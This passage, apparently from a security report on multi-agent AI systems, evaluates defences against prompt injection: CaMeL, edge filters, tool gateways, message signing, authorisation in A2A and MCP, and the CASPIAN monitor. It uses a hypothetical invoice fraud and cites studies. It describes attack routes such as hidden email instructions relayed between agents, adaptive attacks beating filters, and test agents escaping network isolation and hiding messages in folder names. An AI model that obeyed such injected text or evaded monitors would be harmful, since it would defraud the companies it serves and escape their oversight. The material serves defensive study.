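But besides protecting an agent from its own tools, CaMeL protects an orchestrator from its sub-agents' replies. The orchestrator calls its sub-agents as tools, so CaMeL treats their replies as untrusted, and the orchestrator's planning model never receives them. Of the messages between agents, only the instructions sent down to sub-agents remain exposed. Some of the improvement must come from this protection, but the results don't show how much because the researchers don't report how many of the 610 attacks had crossed from one agent to another.

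Every remaining attack crossed a boundary between agents, but CaMeL makes that almost inevitable. If an agent's own tools can't add actions to its plan, a hostile instruction can do so only by arriving in a request from another agent. The nine attacks therefore show that CaMeL worked inside each agent, not that boundaries are the weaker point in groups without CaMeL.

The remaining attacks are rare, but Naik and colleagues estimate that even at a rate of 0.2 percent, or one in 500, a company of 100 people could leak sensitive data within five days. An attacker can also plant the same text in many places and wait for one attempt to succeed.

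The experiment gives the clearest support for the view that the weakness lies in how agents are combined. In the job-applicant example, each agent followed a program based on what it treated as its user's request. A notification agent with stricter checks might have flagged the email to an outsider, but it had no information showing that this part of the request came from the database.

### What multi-CaMeL doesn't cover

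The theorem and the guarantee apply only to trees of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues think multi-CaMeL could extend to agents with several parents if each new parent starts a fresh conversation. Agents that talk as equals, share a memory or exchange messages in a loop are harder, because there may be no clear user whose instructions count as trusted. The company in the Harlow example has a shared supplier file, so the proof doesn't cover its system.

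The experiments also used only hostile text from outside. An attacker who took over the orchestrator or altered its call to the sub-agent in transit could write anything in the message field.

Multi-CaMeL would only partly block even the relayed instruction. It would stop the hidden line in the false Harlow invoice from giving the payments agent a new task. But paying Harlow is already part of the plan, and the account number is data, not an instruction. If the orchestrator's program takes the account number from the email, it will pass the attacker's number in the variables field, and the payments agent will pay the €18,400 into that account while following its program.

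To prevent this, the company would need a security policy, such as allowing payments only to accounts that a person has confirmed. Multi-CaMeL can support such a policy because it tracks each value's origin across agents, but its effect on performance was measured without one. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

How much usefulness a system loses to information-flow controls may also depend on how its agents are arranged. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups in which an agent that handles sensitive data is treated as sensitive from then on. This label and its restrictions spread as agents pass data along. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, sending everything through an orchestrator raised the share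 of restricted calls by about five percentage points compared with direct links between the agents that needed to communicate. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the restrictions overall, but no arrangement eliminated them. The simulation used no language models and restricted whole agents, whereas multi-CaMeL tracks individual values, so its losses could be smaller.

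## What defences at the edge stop and miss

Multi-CaMeL requires developers to rebuild their agents, and it makes some of them much less useful. A perimeter defence, which works only at the system's edge, is easier to adopt because a company can put it around agents it already runs.

### Filters, gateways and admission rules

A filter on user input checks what a person types before any agent reads it. The filter is often a small model trained on harmless text and known attacks, and it blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. A filter on fetched content does the same for emails, web pages and tool results. The company that pays Harlow would mainly need to filter fetched content, because its attackers send emails rather than typing to the agents directly.

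A gateway in front of tools checks actions instead of text. When the payments agent sends the bank a payment request, ordinary software compares the request with fixed rules, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted accounts. The rules still apply even if an attacker has full control over the model's output.

Network separation limits which computers can connect to the agents and which addresses the agents can contact. It has to cover every connection. OpenAI had separated its test agents from each other and from the internet, but the agents got out through a package service they all shared.

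Admission rules determine which outside agents may connect. A company could accept only agents from suppliers it has a contract with, and check the signature on each one's A2A Agent Card. The signature check can establish whose agent it is, but the agent may still send deceptive messages once connected.

### Perimeter defence and zero trust

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, compares a perimeter to airport security. Passengers go through a checkpoint, and after that the airport trusts everyone in the boarding area, which the guide calls an implicit trust zone. A company firewall also creates such a zone, and it does little to stop an attacker who is already inside from moving between machines.

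Zero trust is the main alternative to the perimeter model. NIST defines it as a set of concepts for reducing uncertainty in "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organisation assumes is compromised. Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access it needs for its task. With zero trust, the system would check the orchestrator's identity and authority for each request, whereas a payments agent relying on the perimeter might accept an instruction simply because it came from inside the company.

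Those checks would not necessarily stop a relayed instruction, because the orchestrator that passes it on has the authority to order payments. NIST's definition concerns who may use a resource, and an agent authorised to use the bank can still send money to the wrong place.

Zero trust and perimeter defence also overlap. Rose and colleagues recommend moving the checkpoint as close as possible to the resource it protects, and a gateway directly in front of the bank is such a checkpoint. They expect most organisations to combine the two models.

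### The case for checking at the edge

Most of the attacks in the ROGUE-AI catalogue that researchers demonstrated on shipped products were prompt injections, which usually start with outside text. A filter at the edge can read that text in the attacker's own words. Those words may be gone further in, as happened when an agent on Microsoft's platform reworded the attacker's request. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) cites evidence that models can do much worse when someone rewords a prompt without changing its intent. This is a good reason to check text before agents paraphrase it, although an attacker can also reword the text before sending it.

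Checking text at the edge also takes less computation than checking the messages between agents. A filter that uses a language model needs an extra model call for each text it checks. One invoice email leads to at least two messages between the company's agents, and larger groups of agents can exchange far more text than they take in from outside.

A single filter also raises fewer false alarms than one applied to every internal message. Because most text is harmless, even a low false-positive rate can make a filter unusable. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a filter that was 98.49 percent accurate on 465 test texts, with a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. If the Harlow company received 1,000 harmless emails a day, the filter would wrongly block about five at that rate. If the company also received one real attack a month, its staff would see about 150 false alarms for each one.

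### A group of agents on Amazon Bedrock

In *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks attacked a demonstration app on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI agents. The app's supervisor agent directs three others, which forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and manage peak demand.

The attacker needed only an ordinary user's access to the app's chatbot. The app used Amazon's default prompts, and its filters were off. The researchers worked out how the app distributed requests and what its agents did. They then got commands through to the agents they chose, and those agents revealed details of their own instructions and tools. In one test, the supervisor passed on a request that led the solar agent to file a fraudulent refund ticket.

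Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself, and the service's built-in filter for prompt attacks stopped every attack when the researchers switched it on. This is good evidence for checking at the edge, because the refund request did its harm through a message between two agents, yet a filter at the entrance blocked it. Unit 42 reports no attempt to adapt the attacks to the filter, so the study doesn't show how well the filter would resist someone trying to get past it.

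### Filters against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four stand-alone filters with an automated search that adapted its attacks. After each attempt, the search received the filter's verdict and confidence score. It succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three filters and 71 percent of the time against the fourth. In a competition with over 500 participants, people also found hundreds of attacks that worked.

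Many of the successful texts did not look harmful out of context, so a filter could not block them without also blocking a lot more text that was harmless. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

Developers can adapt too. *WARD* (2026) describes a filter for web agents that its developers train in rounds. In each round, an automated attacker searches for texts that get past the filter, and the filter is then trained on them. The approach is promising, but Nasr and colleagues point out that similar training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only against the kinds of attack used in training. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports that fewer than 1 percent of attacks succeeded against another new filter, but that test used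 a small set of attack prompts written by the filter's own developers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports more recent tests, in which a filter inspected tool results before the model acted on them. The attackers made 200 attempts at each coding and screen-control scenario and 10 at each browser scenario. The browser tests also included a check on the agent's outgoing actions.

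| Test | Successful attempts, no filter (%) | With filter (%) | Scenarios broken at least once, no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26 | 2.05 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87 | 12.80 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer screen | 0.07 | 0.07 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, filter plus action check | 2.64 | 0 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

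The filter stopped more than three quarters of the stronger attacker's attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but that attacker still broke almost as many scenarios as it did without the filter. The share of attempts that succeed matters most to a company worried about mass emails, while a company facing a patient attacker should pay more attention to the number of scenarios broken.

Gray Swan, which built the coding attackers, trained them on the test scenarios themselves, an advantage real attackers usually lack. The browser attacks, by contrast, were developed against an older model, so the combined defence's perfect result against them doesn't show that it would stop an attacker who adapted to it.

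Another safeguard also helped the stronger coding attacker by sending requests to a more vulnerable model. This separate filter, meant to stop misuse for hacking, had redirected about 64 percent of requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

### One success in a hundred attempts

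Suppose a filter misses 1 percent of attacks, and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The probability that it blocks all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the probability that at least one gets through is about 63 percent. In general, for a miss rate p and n attempts:

P(at least one gets through) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defence misses 0.1 percent of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one through. With 1,000 attempts, the chance rises to 63 percent, and emails cost very little to send.

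Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. A filter usually gives the same verdict on the same text, so sending 100 copies of one email is little better than sending one. A language model's response to the same text varies more. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, found that a small open model obeyed the most effective type of attack about half the time. They calculated that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 93.6 percent when one prompt is sent ten times.

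Attackers can do better than the formula predicts if they learn from each failure or reuse an attack that has worked elsewhere. In the public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on several families of models.

Some targets are also much harder than others. The older coding attacker in Anthropic's tests succeeded in 2.05 percent of attempts with the filter on. If those attempts had been independent and the scenarios equally difficult, 200 attempts at each would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker broke only 18, because its successes were concentrated in the easier ones.

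The formula also leaves out what the company learns from blocked emails. If a filter blocks 99 emails, the company has had 99 warnings, and after the first few it could block the sender or have a person read the rest.

### Checking actions instead of text

A gateway can block an action that breaks a rule without recognising the hostile text that prompted it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence set-ups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that depended on the model eventually failed. When ordinary code checked the model's replies, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. But searching for a secret the company already knows is much easier for code than recognising a false bank account.

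Aljumaily and colleagues compared filters with gateways in front of tools. They gave two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, 13 tasks in which a document or other tool output contained a hostile instruction. They ran 156 attack trials for each combination of defence and model. They also checked how many of 33 forms of harmful tool call each gateway let through.

| Defence | Harmful calls let through (of 33) | Successful attacks, 1.5B model (%) | Successful attacks, 7B model (%) |
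|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66 | 86 |
| List of permitted tools | 27 | 42 | 67 |
| Basic check of each call's details | 18 | 10 | 21 |
| Stricter check of each call's details | 6 | 9 | 22 |
| Only calls the user's task needs | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Marked outside text plus a filter, no gateway | – | 10 | 0 |

The rules a gateway enforces matter more than having a gateway. A list of permitted tools stopped few attacks, because most attacks misused a tool the agent was allowed to use. The basic and stricter checks did about equally well against the real models, which didn't disguise their calls, but the stricter check did much better against the 33 prepared calls.

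The filter did better than the best gateway on the larger model. But these attacks were fixed in advance, and the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that the filter might lose this advantage against an attacker who adapts. Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated a model that obeys every hostile instruction. In that simulation, filters gave no protection. The best gateway blocked all severe actions but allowed a less serious one in 23 percent of trials.

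With the real models, all the attacks that got past the best gateway occurred in one task, in which the agent was supposed to write a status report and the attacker made it write a false one. The gateway could check whether the agent was allowed to write the report, but not whether the report was true.

### Edge defences and the Harlow invoice

Suppose the Harlow company filters its incoming email, separates its agents' network from the internet and installs a gateway that allows payments only to accounts in the supplier file.

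| Route | Email filter | Gateway before the bank | Network separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered message | Misses it, because Harlow's email is genuine | Stops it | Helps if it keeps the attacker away from the queue |
| Taken-over agent | Misses an attacker with stolen credentials | Stops it | Helps if the attacker has to connect from outside |
| Relayed instruction | May catch the hidden line | Stops it | Doesn't help, because the company has to accept email |
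| Falsified memory entry | Misses it, because the entry comes through the web form | Misses it, because the account is in the file | Doesn't help, because the form is public |

The gateway works best, but it is only as reliable as the supplier file, which the mail agent may also be able to change. A filter on the web form wouldn't help much, because the attacker enters only a supplier's name and an ordinary account number.

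The email filter is most likely to catch the attack by spotting the line in white type, which an honest supplier would have no reason to hide. An attacker could instead send a polite email in normal type saying that Harlow has changed banks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible lies. Neither a filter nor an employee could tell from the email's wording whether Harlow has changed banks.

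Admission rules make no difference to any of the four frauds, because no outside agent takes part in them. The rules would matter if suppliers' agents sent invoices through A2A. Even then, an attacker who had taken over Harlow's own agent would satisfy the rules.

### Networks without a clear edge

The Harlow company can list its three agents and the places where outside text comes in. But on an open network, where anyone can register an agent, the attacker's agent may be a legitimate member. The fake auditors on Microsoft's test platform were ordinary registered accounts, so an admission rule that required only registration would have let them in.

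*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* argues that most existing security frameworks assume clear trust boundaries, which multi-agent systems lack. This is too sweeping for a system like the one Harlow's customer has, but it describes an open network well. Zero trust doesn't fully solve the problem. Rose and colleagues write that its principles apply within an organisation or between partners, but not to dealings with the anonymous public, because an organisation can't impose its internal policies on outsiders. It may be able to apply some of those policies to registered customers.

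The operator of an open network could make admission stricter, for instance by requiring proof of which company owns each agent. That would make it harder for one person to pose as three auditors. But it would also exclude some honest newcomers, and a verified member can still lie or lose control of its agent.

Each company can still put an edge around its own agents and treat messages from all other members as outside text. A gateway in front of its bank would work as well as it does on a closed network. But a filter would lose much of its cost advantage, because an agent that deals mostly with other members' agents would need almost every incoming message checked.

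## What checking every message stops and misses

A filter on incoming email can't detect a change that an attacker makes later, in the queue between the mail agent and the orchestrator. To detect it, the company that pays Harlow would have to check the messages its agents send each other. Such checks can cover who sent a message, whether it was altered or replayed, what authority the sender has, where the information came from, and whether the content is hostile.

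A message can pass one check and fail another. For example, a payment request may really come from the mail agent, but that agent may have no right to order payments. The orchestrator does have that right, but its instruction may contain a stranger's account number even if nobody altered the message.

### How an agent signs a message

A digital signature covers the first two checks. Each agent has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the other agents can look up. The software around the model, not the model itself, does the signing. To sign the payment instruction, the orchestrator's software takes four steps:

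1. It lists the sender, the recipient, the task number, the time, a random number that it will never use again, and the text.
2. It puts these in a fixed order and format, because both sides have to work from identical data.
3. It runs the result through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. If someone changes one digit of the account number, the fingerprint changes completely.
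4. It computes the signature from the fingerprint and the private key, and sends it with the message.

The payments agent's software recalculates the fingerprint from what it received and uses the orchestrator's public key to check that the signature matches. It also checks that the message names the payments agent as the recipient and belongs to an open task. The software rejects the message if its timestamp is too old or if the software has seen its one-time number before.

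Each field helps prevent a different attack. Without the recipient, an attacker could send one agent an instruction meant for another, and without the task number, they could reuse an approval for one invoice on another. Without the one-time number, an attacker could resend a genuine instruction and make the company pay twice. The timestamp limits how long the software has to store old one-time numbers. But these fields don't reveal when an attacker has blocked a message. To detect that, the agents would have to number their messages in sequence or expect a reply.

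*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a working system that signs people's messages to their agents in a similar way and rejects any message more than 300 seconds old. It uses HMAC, which takes less computation and has the sender and the checker share one secret key. The checker could therefore produce a valid signature itself, so the signature can't prove to an outsider who wrote the message. If a group of agents shared one key, a compromised agent could pose as any of the others.

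Encryption doesn't replace a signature. *Card signing*, from the documentation of the agent-building framework AG2, explains that TLS authenticates a connection, while a signature travels with the signed object. The documentation is about Agent Cards, but the same applies to messages. An intermediary that can change messages despite TLS still couldn't produce a valid signature for an altered message without the sender's key.

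### What A2A and MCP require

Neither standard requires agents to sign their messages. A2A requires encrypted connections in production, and an agent has to authenticate every request it receives. But the messages themselves don't identify the user or client, according to *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*. The connection establishes identity, so a stored or forwarded message carries no proof of who sent it.

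Agents may sign their A2A Agent Cards. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that other agents send their work to the attacker. A signature exposes the changed address, but the company still has to decide whether it trusts the organisation that signed the card.

*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, lists the fields of an A2A message. None is for a signature, although developers could add one through an extension.

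Authorisation is optional in MCP. For servers that use it over HTTP, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send an access token with every request and the server to check that the token was issued for that server. This stops a malicious server from using a token it has received to access another server. Programs that communicate directly on the same computer should get their credentials from their local environment instead.

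An MCP token shows what the caller may do, such as read files, but it doesn't cover the text of the request. An attacker inside a gateway could change the account number in a payment request without changing the token.

### Permission to act for someone else

The payments agent needs to know whether the orchestrator sent an instruction and whether the company's accountant has allowed the orchestrator to order this payment. Security engineers call this permission delegated authority.

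A2A requires authorisation checks on every operation but lets each developer decide the rules. An agent that lacks permission can pause its task and ask for it. If another agent assigned the task, that agent can pause too, and so on up the chain until the request reaches a person. AGNTCY points out that A2A doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. An agent also can't assume that permission for one step covers later messages in the same task. Ghumare warns that if the credentials return through the chain inside messages, every agent on the way can read them.

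A2A messages also have no field that names the requested action. The payments agent has to work out from ordinary prose whether the orchestrator is requesting a payment, a refund or a change of account. A rule such as "the mail agent may not order payments" therefore has no field to match in the message. It can take effect only when the payments agent calls the bank's tool through MCP, because that call names the tool.

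AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the action it wants. The declaration could only narrow what the sender may already do, since otherwise any agent could gain new rights by declaring them. AGNTCY also sketches a permission record that would list the user, the agents acting for that user, the task number, the permitted action, the resource it affects and an expiry time. Neither is in use yet. AGNTCY has an interest in these gaps because it builds tools to fill them, but its description matches the A2A specification.

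A record like this could limit the payments agent to one payment of €18,400 to one account. But the accountant still has to approve the right account, and may well approve the wrong one if the request shows Harlow's name beside the attacker's account number.

### The five checks and the Harlow invoice

The table assumes simple rules of authority: the mail agent may report invoices, the orchestrator may order payments, and the web form may update supplier details.

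| Route | Sender | Alteration or replay | Authority | Origin | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered message | Misses it if the check covers only the connection | Stops it | Misses it | May show that the new account number has no recorded source | Misses an ordinary account number |
| Taken-over agent | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Unreliable if the agent reports its own sources | Misses an ordinary account number |
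| Relayed instruction | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Shows that the account number came from an email | May catch the hidden line |
| Falsified memory entry | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Shows that the account number came from the web form, if the file records this | Misses an ordinary account number |

Signing messages stops only the first fraud. A mail agent under an attacker's control can still sign false summaries. Keeping the signing key in separate software makes it harder to steal, but the agent can still use that software to sign them. An uncompromised mail agent will also sign a summary that contains the attacker's hidden line. In both cases, the signature can still show investigators afterwards which agent sent the false account number.

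A stricter rule about who has authority would do much more. If the accountant alone could introduce a new account, even in the supplier file, all four frauds would fail unless the attacker also deceived the accountant.

A provenance record is the most useful check against the relayed instruction and the falsified entry, but it doesn't settle whether the company should pay. If Harlow really changed banks, its new account number would also arrive by email or through the web form. The record gives the company a reason to hold the payment and call Harlow on a phone number it already has. Ordinary software has to keep this record, as it does in multi-CaMeL, because a model that summarises an email may leave out where an account number came from.

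### Fourteen routes into a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured the effects of such checks in a group of six agents that analyse companies' financial filings. An orchestrator directs the other five, which retrieve documents, run calculations, analyse the results, check compliance with regulations and write the output. The attacker controls some of the text the agents read, but none of the agents.

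Paul and Nandy tried 14 routes of attack in four groups. Three used the user's prompt, four used tool results or tool descriptions, and four used messages between agents. The other three manipulated how the orchestrator coordinates the work, for example by making it send a compliance task to an agent without compliance rules. They wrote 50 hostile texts for each route, tested them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among the three models.

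At first the agents had only warnings in their prompts. The researchers then added four defences, separately and together:

- Agents signed every message and attached a provenance record, and receivers set aside unsigned messages.
- A filter at the boundary of every agent checked the format and length of each text and looked for instructions in it.
- Each agent could use only the tools that its role required.
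- A monitor looked for unusual patterns of communication.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The last column is the average across all 14 routes, calculated from the rates for the four groups.

| Defence | User's prompt (%) | Tool results (%) | Messages between agents (%) | Orchestrator's coordination (%) | All routes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 | 31.2 |
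| Signing and provenance | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 | 21.0 |
| Filter at every boundary | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 | 18.1 |
| Limited tools | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 | 26.1 |
| Communication monitor | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 | 21.7 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Paul and Nandy report an overall rate of 4.2 percent for the four defences together, but the rates for their four groups average 3.2 percent. By either figure, the combination did far better than any single defence. The filter reduced the overall rate the most. Signing and provenance cut attacks through messages between agents by 91 percent, but did nothing against attacks through prompts or tool results.

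It is hard to see how signatures could have produced that 91 percent. The attacker controls no agents, so a hostile instruction normally gets into a message when an honest agent reads it and passes it on, and that agent would sign the message. Paul and Nandy correctly explain that injected instructions can't forge a signature, but a relayed instruction would already have a valid one. Perhaps the provenance records accounted for most of the 91 percent, or perhaps the tests inserted messages that no agent had signed. The researchers didn't test signing without provenance, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

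Two other numbers are puzzling. Paul and Nandy credit signing with stopping three of the four attack routes between agents. The fourth route floods the receiver with so much text that it loses its own instructions, and this worked 28 percent of the time without the new defences. If signing had no effect on flooding, the average across the four routes couldn't fall below 7 percent, even if the other three never worked, yet the reported average is 2.8 percent. The boundary filter limits the length of messages and checks them for instructions, but it left the success rate of attacks through messages between agents at exactly 31 percent.

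The study is therefore reasonable evidence for combining different kinds of defence, but weak evidence for signing in particular. It covers one system, with models from 2024. The researchers refined their hostile texts to get past the warnings in the prompts, but not to get past the new defences, and they acknowledge that an attacker who adapts might succeed more often.

### Checking who is behind an action

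Kodathala's aiAuthZ, a gateway that runs on a separate computer, checks permissions when an agent tries to use a tool. It verifies the signature on each message from a person and links the agent's next tool calls to that person. It then decides whether that person may use the tool as each call requests. The agent cannot read or change the rules, which can limit files, web addresses and recipients.

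This protects against someone who pretends to be the owner. A message can claim that the owner approved an action, but the gateway checks only whose key signed the message. Kodathala compared the full system with simpler designs on nine cases from the two-week test by Shapira and colleagues. The full system blocked all nine, rules about tools and their inputs without checking the person's identity blocked four, and delegation tokens alone blocked none.

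The five extra cases involved tools that the owner was allowed to use and the impostor was not. Without a check on who was asking, the rules had to allow the tool for both or forbid it for both. Kodathala rebuilt the simpler designs from their descriptions, and a delegation system normally works with a separate set of rules, so the comparison shows what each part adds, not how well rival products work.

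In another test, 15 models faced eight attacks, five times each. The models varied widely in how often they refused on their own. Claude Fable 5 never attempted a dangerous action, while Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, did so in four attacks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in five. With the gateway, no attack succeeded on any model. As Kodathala concedes, that follows almost directly from the setup, because the rules reserved the dangerous tools for the owner and the attacker was not the owner.

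A test closer to the Harlow fraud used AgentDojo's simulated bank. The hostile text appeared in material the agent read while working for its real user, so the signature was valid and the identity check did not stop the attack. The gateway relied instead on a list of known payees. It blocked seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes.

The gateway also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 percent on both models tested. No attack had succeeded on either model even without a defence, so on this test the gateway reduced usefulness with no measured security benefit.

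### Looking for attacks across many messages

The checks so far judge one message or action at a time, so they can miss an attack made of many steps that each look harmless, like the questions one agent on Microsoft's platform asked another. In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) try to detect such attacks from how agents influence each other.

Their system follows four kinds of interaction: messages, shared memory, tool results and the execution of actions. The researchers call all four "channels", which is wider than either the connection between agents or the words sent over it. For each kind of interaction, CASPIAN estimates how much agent i influences agent j:

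influence of i on j = I(u ; v | h)

Here u summarises what agent i did, v summarises how agent j then behaved, and h summarises agent j's own earlier behaviour. The expression measures how much u helps to predict v once h is known. If the orchestrator always approves Harlow's invoices, another approval after the mail agent's summary is weak evidence that the summary influenced it, while a sudden request for a new account is stronger evidence.

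CASPIAN puts these estimates in a grid with a row and a column for each agent. It then calculates the grid's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two strongest patterns of influence. The gap between them is:

g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

A large gap means one pattern dominates, and Venkatesh and colleagues found that the gap stays large during normal cooperation. An attack may be starting when λ₁ and the sum of both values grow while the gap shrinks. For example, if λ₁ rises from 2.0 to 2.4 and λ₂ from 0.5 to 1.2, the gap falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

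CASPIAN raises the alarm at once if there is also a strong enough path between agents and either the pattern has changed suddenly or the influence has spread across several kinds of interaction. Otherwise it keeps monitoring for 1/g turns, rounded up (two in this example). As published, the test for a sudden change adds little, because any shrinking gap will normally pass it. The test compares the fall in the gap with the same fall divided by the previous λ₂/λ₁, a ratio that is normally less than one.

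The researchers ran 558 attacks and 169 harmless tasks in four frameworks, with GPT-5.4 as the main model. Many of the attacks came from ACIARENA, the benchmark by An and colleagues. The table shows results for AutoGen, with each detector set to raise false alarms in 5 percent of harmless cases.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks detected (%) | Detected within five turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
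| Prompt Guard 2 | Single messages | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| Language model as judge | One turn | 41.2 | 21.5 |
| Language model as judge | Last ten turns | 61.2 | 44.1 |
| BlindGuard | Pattern of communication | 64.5 | 52.1 |
| Language model as judge | Complete record, afterwards | 71.3 | – |
| CASPIAN | All four kinds of interaction | 86.8 | 79.2 |

The same kind of judge detected more attacks when it saw more of the conversation, which is good evidence that single messages don't contain enough information. Across all the frameworks, CASPIAN detected 79.0 percent of attacks when it used all four kinds of interaction, but only 61.2 percent when it used messages alone. A company that checks every message but ignores shared memory and tools would lose much of this improvement in detection.

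CASPIAN's reported detection rate of 84.2 percent in a framework called LLM Debate also needs caution. Venkatesh and colleagues give that figure when comparing CASPIAN with other detectors. Their more detailed results for the same framework range from 71.8 to 76.1 percent, depending on the attack and benchmark, so no average of them could reach 84.2 percent.

CASPIAN also tries to identify the agent where an attack started, the agent that strengthened it most and the agent that carried it to the others. In AutoGen, it found the starting agent in 83 to 86 percent of successful attacks, but got all three roles right in only 46 to 51 percent. These results could help investigators with thousands of messages to read, if they treat them as leads and not as proof.

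Detection within five turns would be too late for the Harlow company, whose money leaves the bank after two messages. CASPIAN suits longer tasks, where someone can still stop the agents after an alarm. It also needs records of everything the agents do, which companies may not want to share with each other. Venkatesh and colleagues didn't test attackers who try to avoid detection.

### Delay, false alarms and keys

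Most of these checks are fast compared with the models they protect. In Paul and Nandy's system, signing a message took 3 milliseconds and filtering it took 12. That adds 225 milliseconds, or 4.7 percent, to a 4.8-second task with 15 messages between agents. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per gateway decision, while model calls took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds. Venkatesh and colleagues report that CASPIAN adds less than 1 percent to the running time.

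Using a large language model to judge every message would be much slower. If each judgement took as long as Kodathala's model calls and had to finish before the agents could continue, checking 15 messages would add between 16 seconds and about three minutes.

False alarms are a bigger problem than delay for checks that judge content or behaviour. The filter used by Paul and Nandy wrongly flags 2.3 percent of harmless texts. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 15 harmless messages is:

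1 − 0.977¹⁵ ≈ 29 percent

False alarms would then stop nearly a third of harmless tasks. CASPIAN checks each task as a whole, so its false alarm rate doesn't grow with the number of messages, but at the 5 percent setting, 1,000 harmless tasks a day would still produce about 50 false alarms.

Signatures rarely cause false alarms when the software works properly, but the company has to give each agent a key, replace keys regularly and cancel the key of any agent that an attacker takes over. Until the company cancels that key, the attacker's messages will pass every signature check. Some agents exist only for a single task, so software has to issue and cancel their keys automatically.

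Within one company, AGNTCY can base an agent's identity on its registration with an existing login service such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID. Between companies, someone normally has to register each agent with each partner. A draft internet standard would instead let an agent's software identify itself by a web address where its owner publishes a public key. The July 2026 version of MCP already recommends this when the two sides have no earlier registration. The agent's identity then depends on who controls that web address.

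Small setup mistakes can also defeat the checks. If a company runs several copies of aiAuthZ that each keep their own list of one-time numbers, an attacker can replay a message to a copy that hasn't seen it. Kodathala also found that when agents kept their built-in tools for running commands and opening files, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. No check works on messages that don't pass through it, like the ones OpenAI's test agents hid in folder names.

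### Why repeated checks can miss the same attack

With a filter at every boundary, a hostile instruction that passes through three agents has to get past several checks. If each check missed 19 percent of attacks and the misses were independent, three checks together would miss only 0.7 percent. But Paul and Nandy use the same trained classifier at every boundary, so the misses are unlikely to be independent.

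A simple model shows the effect. Let b be the share of attacks that the classifier can never recognise, and let q be its chance of missing any other attack at each check. After k checks, the share of attacks that it misses is:

b + (1 − b) × qᵏ

If b and q are both 10 percent, one check misses 19 percent of attacks and three checks miss 10.1 percent. More checks with the same classifier can't bring the miss rate below 10 percent, and each one adds false alarms. The agents may reword the text between checks, which could make an attack easier or harder to recognise. Paul and Nandy don't report how often their classifier missed the same attack at more than one boundary.

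Some attacks may get past nearly any check that looks only at the text. When Kodathala gave the eight attacks to a content-safety classifier, it flagged only four, because the others looked like ordinary requests. A second model might also fail to flag a polite note about a new bank account, and its agreement would prove as little as the fake auditors' agreement did.

A second check adds more when it uses different information. Neither a list of known payees nor a call to Harlow's phone number on file depends on how convincing the email is. These checks can also fail, for instance if an attacker has already changed the list or the number, but that takes more than writing a message that one classifier misses.
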